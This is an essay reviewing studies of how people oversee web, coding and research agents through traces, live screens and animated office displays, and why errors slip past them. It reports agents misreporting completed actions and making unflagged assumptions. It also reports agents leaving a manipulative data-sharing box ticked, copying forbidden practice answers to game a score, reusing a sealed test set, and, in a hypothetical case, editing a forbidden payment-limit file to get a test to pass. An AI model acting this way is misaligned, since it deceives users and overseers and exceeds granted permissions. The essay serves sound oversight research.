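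## Supervising software agents through logs, live screens and animated offices

An overseer who knows which kinds of task an AI agent gets wrong still has to find the errors in a particular run. A software agent may open dozens of web pages, run commands and change files while its overseer does something else. She can read a trace, which lists the agent's plan, actions and reasons in text, or watch a live screen, which has temporal realism because it shows the browser or terminal as the agent uses it. Some newer tools show each agent as a character at a desk. Experiments with traces and screens suggest that an overseer can navigate a run faster and feel more confident in her judgment without catching more errors.

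### Errors that people missed in a written trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Users can edit the agent's plan before it starts. While the agent works, they see a written trace beside a live view of the browser, and the system saves screenshots for later.

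In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent to run three tasks at once: put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart, collect all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. All were familiar with AI agents but had not used this one. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, person and agent together got the pizza task wrong in one of nine attempts, the recipe task in five of ten, and the aquarium task in ten of twelve.

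The mistakes were small but changed the result. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed, one because the agent had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right time. A live view shows such a choice only to someone who is watching, and eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running while they did other things.

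The failed pizza order shows what a live view can add. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser contained only two items. A log like this can repeat the agent's mistakes because it is partly the agent's own account of its work. The web page provided evidence that didn't depend on that account.

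Some participants noticed a warning sign but did not act on it. One remarked that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway. A different display could not have made the problem much more visible to this participant, who had already seen it.

### Summaries of the process and of the result

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions and their order. A "citation" summary explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had apparently met, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

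Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used all three to judge answers from finished runs. They could mark each answer right or wrong, or say they had too little information. They still had access to the full trace. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Right results judged correctly | Average time per task |
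|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

The ranking is tentative because each summary was tested on its own three tasks, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. Participants' explanations of their decisions are more informative. When they accepted a wrong result, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One participant wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves.

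An agent can follow a sensible plan but carry out one step badly, for example by opening the right page and not scrolling down. A flowchart shows the plan but not the failure to scroll. One participant said that a path different from their own was a reason to double-check, so errors on a familiar-looking path are likely to get less scrutiny. This resembles the way people judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans.

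Leaving out the process also had drawbacks. People using the specification returned to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary, and some complained that they could not fit the pieces together. Two participants suggested a live animation of the process as a more intuitive display. Nobody tested one, but participants in the naval study who could replay events were slower than those with no tool.

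On average, people liked the specification best and the flowchart least of the three, so their preferences roughly matched their accuracy. One participant in the first study had asked for a flow diagram, but a request made before trying a display is weak evidence for it.

### Faster and more confident, with as many errors missed

For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the trace. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown, and a red cross as contradicted by the evidence. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand but followed the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick.

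Twelve new participants from a large technology company each judged eight results from an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, four with the new interface and four with a version of the original trace. In each set, two results were right and two were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could browse the web freely.

Overall accuracy was 72.9% with the original trace and 77.1% with the new interface, a difference of two answers out of 48. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report an effect of 0.18 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94) and conclude that accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Their published averages also let readers work out which answers changed.

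| Measure | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right results accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a right result | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result | 3.64 | 4.82 |

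Participants caught the same number of errors with either interface. Accuracy improved only because they no longer rejected two correct results, which saves work but does not prevent any harm.

They did catch errors about 40 seconds faster, although the confidence interval for that difference includes zero. If the saving is real, someone with many runs to review could check about seven in the time six used to take, but would still miss nearly half of the wrong results.

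The change in confidence is more troubling. With the original trace, people were much less sure when they accepted a wrong result than when they accepted a right one, so an overseer could have found a good share of the errors by rechecking the results she had accepted with least confidence. With the new interface, people were about as sure of the wrong results they accepted as of the right ones.

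The rise from 3.64 to 4.82 is 0.85 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88. It is based on only 11 answers for each interface, some of which may have come from the same people. A larger experiment could well find a smaller effect.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green ticks contributed, because they were conspicuous and some were wrong. One participant noticed that the system seemed "100% confident" whenever it showed a tick. Another accepted results because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all made sense, the same reasoning that had misled people using the flowchart. The researchers also think free use of the browser may have evened out performance, since many participants redid the task themselves. Several said they would not do this in everyday life.

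This interface's layout and tick marks alone made people more confident in mistaken judgments, even though nothing in it resembled a person or a physical place. Removing faces from a display therefore does not eliminate the risk of unwarranted confidence.

### Watching the agent's plan and screen side by side

Someone supervising a web agent also has to watch the pages it visits, because some use dark patterns, which are designs meant to mislead users. For example, a page may tick a box in advance that shares the user's data, or add an extra item to the cart. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each for *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. They tested agents on the sites, then people, then people overseeing an agent.

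The agents sometimes noticed a trick and went along with it. Two noted in their written reasoning that a data-sharing box was already ticked, but left it ticked because unticking it was not part of the task. An overseer could have caught this by reading the reasoning, but someone watching only the screen would have seen the agent fill in a form and move on.

In the second part, 22 people did eight of the tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator, a web agent, on the other eight by watching recordings that showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its screen in the other. They could pause the video, let it continue as a sign of approval, or skip the task if they disagreed. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulative pages.

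Tang and colleagues state that people fell for fewer tricks in 14 of the 16 tasks when they oversaw the agent, but their published rates show improvement in ten tasks, no change in four and a decline in two. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from oversight, because in earlier runs without an overseer, Operator avoided the tricks in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. The table gives the average of the published avoidance rates for each of the two groups of pages.

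| What Operator had done without an overseer | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the trick (11 pages) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask (5 pages) | 33% | 54% |

The agent would probably have succeeded on the first group without an overseer. The overseer's decision mattered on the second group, where people fell for the trick almost half the time. They still did better than they had alone, perhaps because they often skipped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Skipping the task could avoid a trick even when they hadn't recognised it.

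The two panels made it harder to follow what was happening. Eight participants described switching between the plan and the screen, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researcher whether that was right.

People also tended to look only where the agent went. Four admitted that they had focused on the product it selected and overlooked the manipulation of other products. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then later returned to the website and realised that they might be too small. A live screen accurately shows where the agent went, but the better option may be somewhere it never looked. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study similarly complained that they could check the facts the agent had found, but not whether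 it had searched thoroughly.

This evidence comes from observation and interviews, since Tang and colleagues did not compare the two panels with any other display. In the questionnaires, people said they had noticed nothing manipulative 66% of the time when overseeing and 59% of the time when working alone. With 176 answers in each condition, that gap is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it only weakly supports the claim that oversight made people less aware. Tang and colleagues recommend, but have not tested, placing the agent's reasoning on the web page next to the items it concerns, which would at least spare the overseer from looking back and forth.

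### Looking up facts about a long run

Some coding and research agents work for hours and leave transcripts that few people would want to read. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that sorts such a transcript into several views: a feed that makes reasoning look different from tool use, a timeline of how the agent spent its time, and views of the terminal and the files. The paper compares this interface with Hermes Dashboard, the existing viewer for the same agent.

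Eight people each used AgentGUI to answer 14 or 15 questions about one run, such as how long a step took or which files the agent had produced. They used the dashboard to answer as many questions about a different run. With AgentGUI, they took an average of 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard. They also found AgentGUI less demanding and less frustrating.

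Because the sample had only eight people, Zhao and colleagues used an exact test. They took the difference in each person's time between the two interfaces, then reversed the signs of these eight differences in all 256 possible combinations. Only six combinations gave an average difference at least as large as the real one, so the p-value was 6/256, or 0.023. For questions about the time breakdown it was 0.008, the lowest this test can produce, so all eight people must have been faster with AgentGUI. This is good evidence that AgentGUI helped these people on these runs, but it is little guide to how much it would help others.

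Inspection was also slow with both interfaces. At the average speeds, answering a full set of questions took about 35 minutes with the dashboard and 22 with AgentGUI, while the runs had lasted between 19 and 40 minutes. An overseer who inspected every run this closely would save little time by delegating.

Looking up a fact is also easier than noticing that something is wrong. The quiz asked people specific questions and directed them to the relevant information, whereas an overseer usually has to think of the question herself. A test of oversight would be harder. It would ask people whether they approved of the agent's work and count how many objected. The runs contained suitable material for this. In one, the agent had to write instructions that would help a language model answer medical questions. Its task forbade copying the answers to the practice questions into the final instructions,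 but it did so anyway. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. In another run, an agent training an image classifier used the sealed final test twice.

Zhao and colleagues also let a second AI inspect finished work. This inspector breaks the task into criteria, looks for evidence in the transcript and files, and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. With one small model, a single inspection raised the share of completed work from 44% to 78% over 50 runs. But the scoring program checked only that 15 required files were present, so the figures do not measure whether the contents were right.

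AgentGUI's home screen is a cartoon office where each agent has a desk, but the user study did not test it. The study's questions and comparison concerned the views of a single run, so the faster answers are evidence for clearer information and don't support the office design.

### Coding agents as office workers

The best documented of these offices is *Pixel Agents*, an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. It shows a small office in the style of an old video game, where each character represents one terminal window running Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code writes a transcript of its actions to a file, and the extension reads each new line and animates the character to match.

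| Event in the transcript | What the character does |
|---|---|
| The agent writes or edits a file, runs a command or starts a sub-agent | Sits at its desk and types |
| The agent reads or searches files, or fetches a web page | Sits at its desk and reads |
| The agent finishes its turn | Shows a green tick for two seconds, with a chime |
| The agent uses a tool that may need permission, and five seconds pass without a new entry | Shows amber dots until the user clicks or work resumes |
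| The agent has nothing to do | Wanders around the office |

These animations reflect the agent's activity more accurately than the looping clerk in the finance manager's imagined interface, because recorded events trigger the typing and reading. But some of the signals are guesses. The extension infers a request for permission from the five-second silence, so a slow tool that writes no progress reports could presumably set off the dots when the agent needs nothing. When the agent uses tools, a dedicated transcript entry marks the end of the turn about 98% of the time. When the agent only writes text, the extension treats five seconds of silence as the end of the turn. The wandering is random, so it isn't a sign of impatience.

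The developers present *Pixel Agents* as a way to make agents visible and manageable, and invite users to watch the characters react in real time. The developer of *pixtuoid*, a similar office that runs in a terminal, argues that people who run several coding agents keep switching windows to find out which one is stuck, which is waiting for permission and which finished ten minutes ago. According to the developer, a row of characters shows all of this at a glance.

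The argument is plausible for this purpose. Suppose a developer runs five agents, and each stops for permission twice an hour. If she checks the terminals every ten minutes, a stopped agent waits five minutes on average, and together the agents lose 50 minutes of work per hour. If she notices the amber dots within half a minute, they lose at most five. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this helps with handover, the least demanding grade of oversight.

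At the end of May 2026, the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, Pixel Agents HQ, showed about 7,800 stars, which users give to projects they want to bookmark or recommend. The stars show that people are interested in the idea, but not that it helps them supervise agents. Users of the naval displays were also interested in designs that slowed them down.

An interface can show what agents are doing at a glance without using animated characters. Pentagon's *Agent Status*, part of the documentation for another tool, describes a coloured ring around each agent's icon that pulses green while the agent is active. It also describes notes that show details without a click. If people notice a pulsing ring as quickly as a typing figure, the benefit comes from having every agent's state in one place, not from human-likeness.

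### A permitted edit and a forbidden one

Suppose a developer at the finance manager's company asks a coding agent to fix how invoices display rounded totals. She allows it to change only the file that formats the invoices. At 14:03 the agent edits that file. A test still fails, so at 14:06 it edits a second file, which sets how much money the payment agent may send without approval.

In Pixel Agents, the character types during both edits. The animation depends on the tool the agent uses, not the file it changes, so it is the same for forbidden and permitted edits. Like the clerk's random frown, it gives an overseer no information about errors. She can point at the character or select it to see a label with its activity, but an edit may take less than a second, and she would have to look at that moment.

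A log of changes separates the two edits because it records the file.

| Display | Permitted edit at 14:03 | Forbidden edit at 14:06 |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Types | Types |
| Log of changes | Invoice format file, four lines changed | Payment limit file, one line changed |
| Log checked against the instructions | Permitted | Outside instructions |
| Check before each edit | Edit goes ahead | Software blocks the edit |

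A plain log still depends on the reader to notice the error. If the agent makes 40 edits in an afternoon and one is in the wrong file, she could skim past it, as people skimmed past the estimated aquarium price. Grouping the log by file would reduce it to two rows, one with 39 edits and one with a single edit to a file she had never mentioned. CHEX gave naval participants this kind of help, but here the forbidden event has the advantage of being easy to define in advance.

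The method in the last row of the table doesn't depend on a person noticing anything. Anthropic's documentation for developers includes an example in which Claude tries to create a protected settings file and a short program blocks the action before it happens. The example covers only the tools for writing and editing files, but an agent can also change a file by running a command, so a check like this would need to cover commands too. For the same reason, a log should compare the files before and after the run, not just list the edits the agent made with its editing tool. The pizza order went wrong because the participant relied on a list of reported actions and did not look in the cart.

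None of these displays shows whether the permitted edit was correct, and an animation of typing doesn't show whether the edit was permitted either. If the agent rounded every total down when the law requires rounding to the nearest cent, the log would still show four changed lines in the correct file. The developer would have to read the lines or test them on invoices with known totals.

A pictorial display could show the forbidden edit if its designer connected the picture to the right information. In Agentis, a tool published by gpu-cli, a code repository appears as an island and each file as a building, and the display shows agents working among them. An agent that edits the payment limits would be working at a different building. This could alert the overseer if she knows which buildings are off limits and is watching at 14:06. Colouring the forbidden buildings red would help her recognise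 them, and adding a log of visits would help if she wasn't watching.

### What a test of the animated office would have to measure

The user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Tang and Zhao and their colleagues varied how much information people saw, how it was arranged and whether people worked alone. None compared a display with characters to one without them, so they can't show whether an animated office helps or hinders error detection.

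The office could still do harm in a way that a ring or a log might not, because a character that types steadily looks productive even when the agent has run the same failing command 30 times. In experiments with AI advisers, photographs and names made no measurable difference to reliance, but a warm manner increased it. An office worker drawn in a few dozen pixels may be too crude to increase reliance.

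Researchers could settle this by adapting the earlier comparison of a face with a plain coloured light. People would watch the same recorded runs, shown as characters, as coloured rings driven by the same events, or as a log of changes. Some agents would stop and wait for help, and a few would edit forbidden files. Neither the characters nor the rings would show these edits, so if people watching characters let more of them through than people watching rings, the human form itself would be making them less careful.
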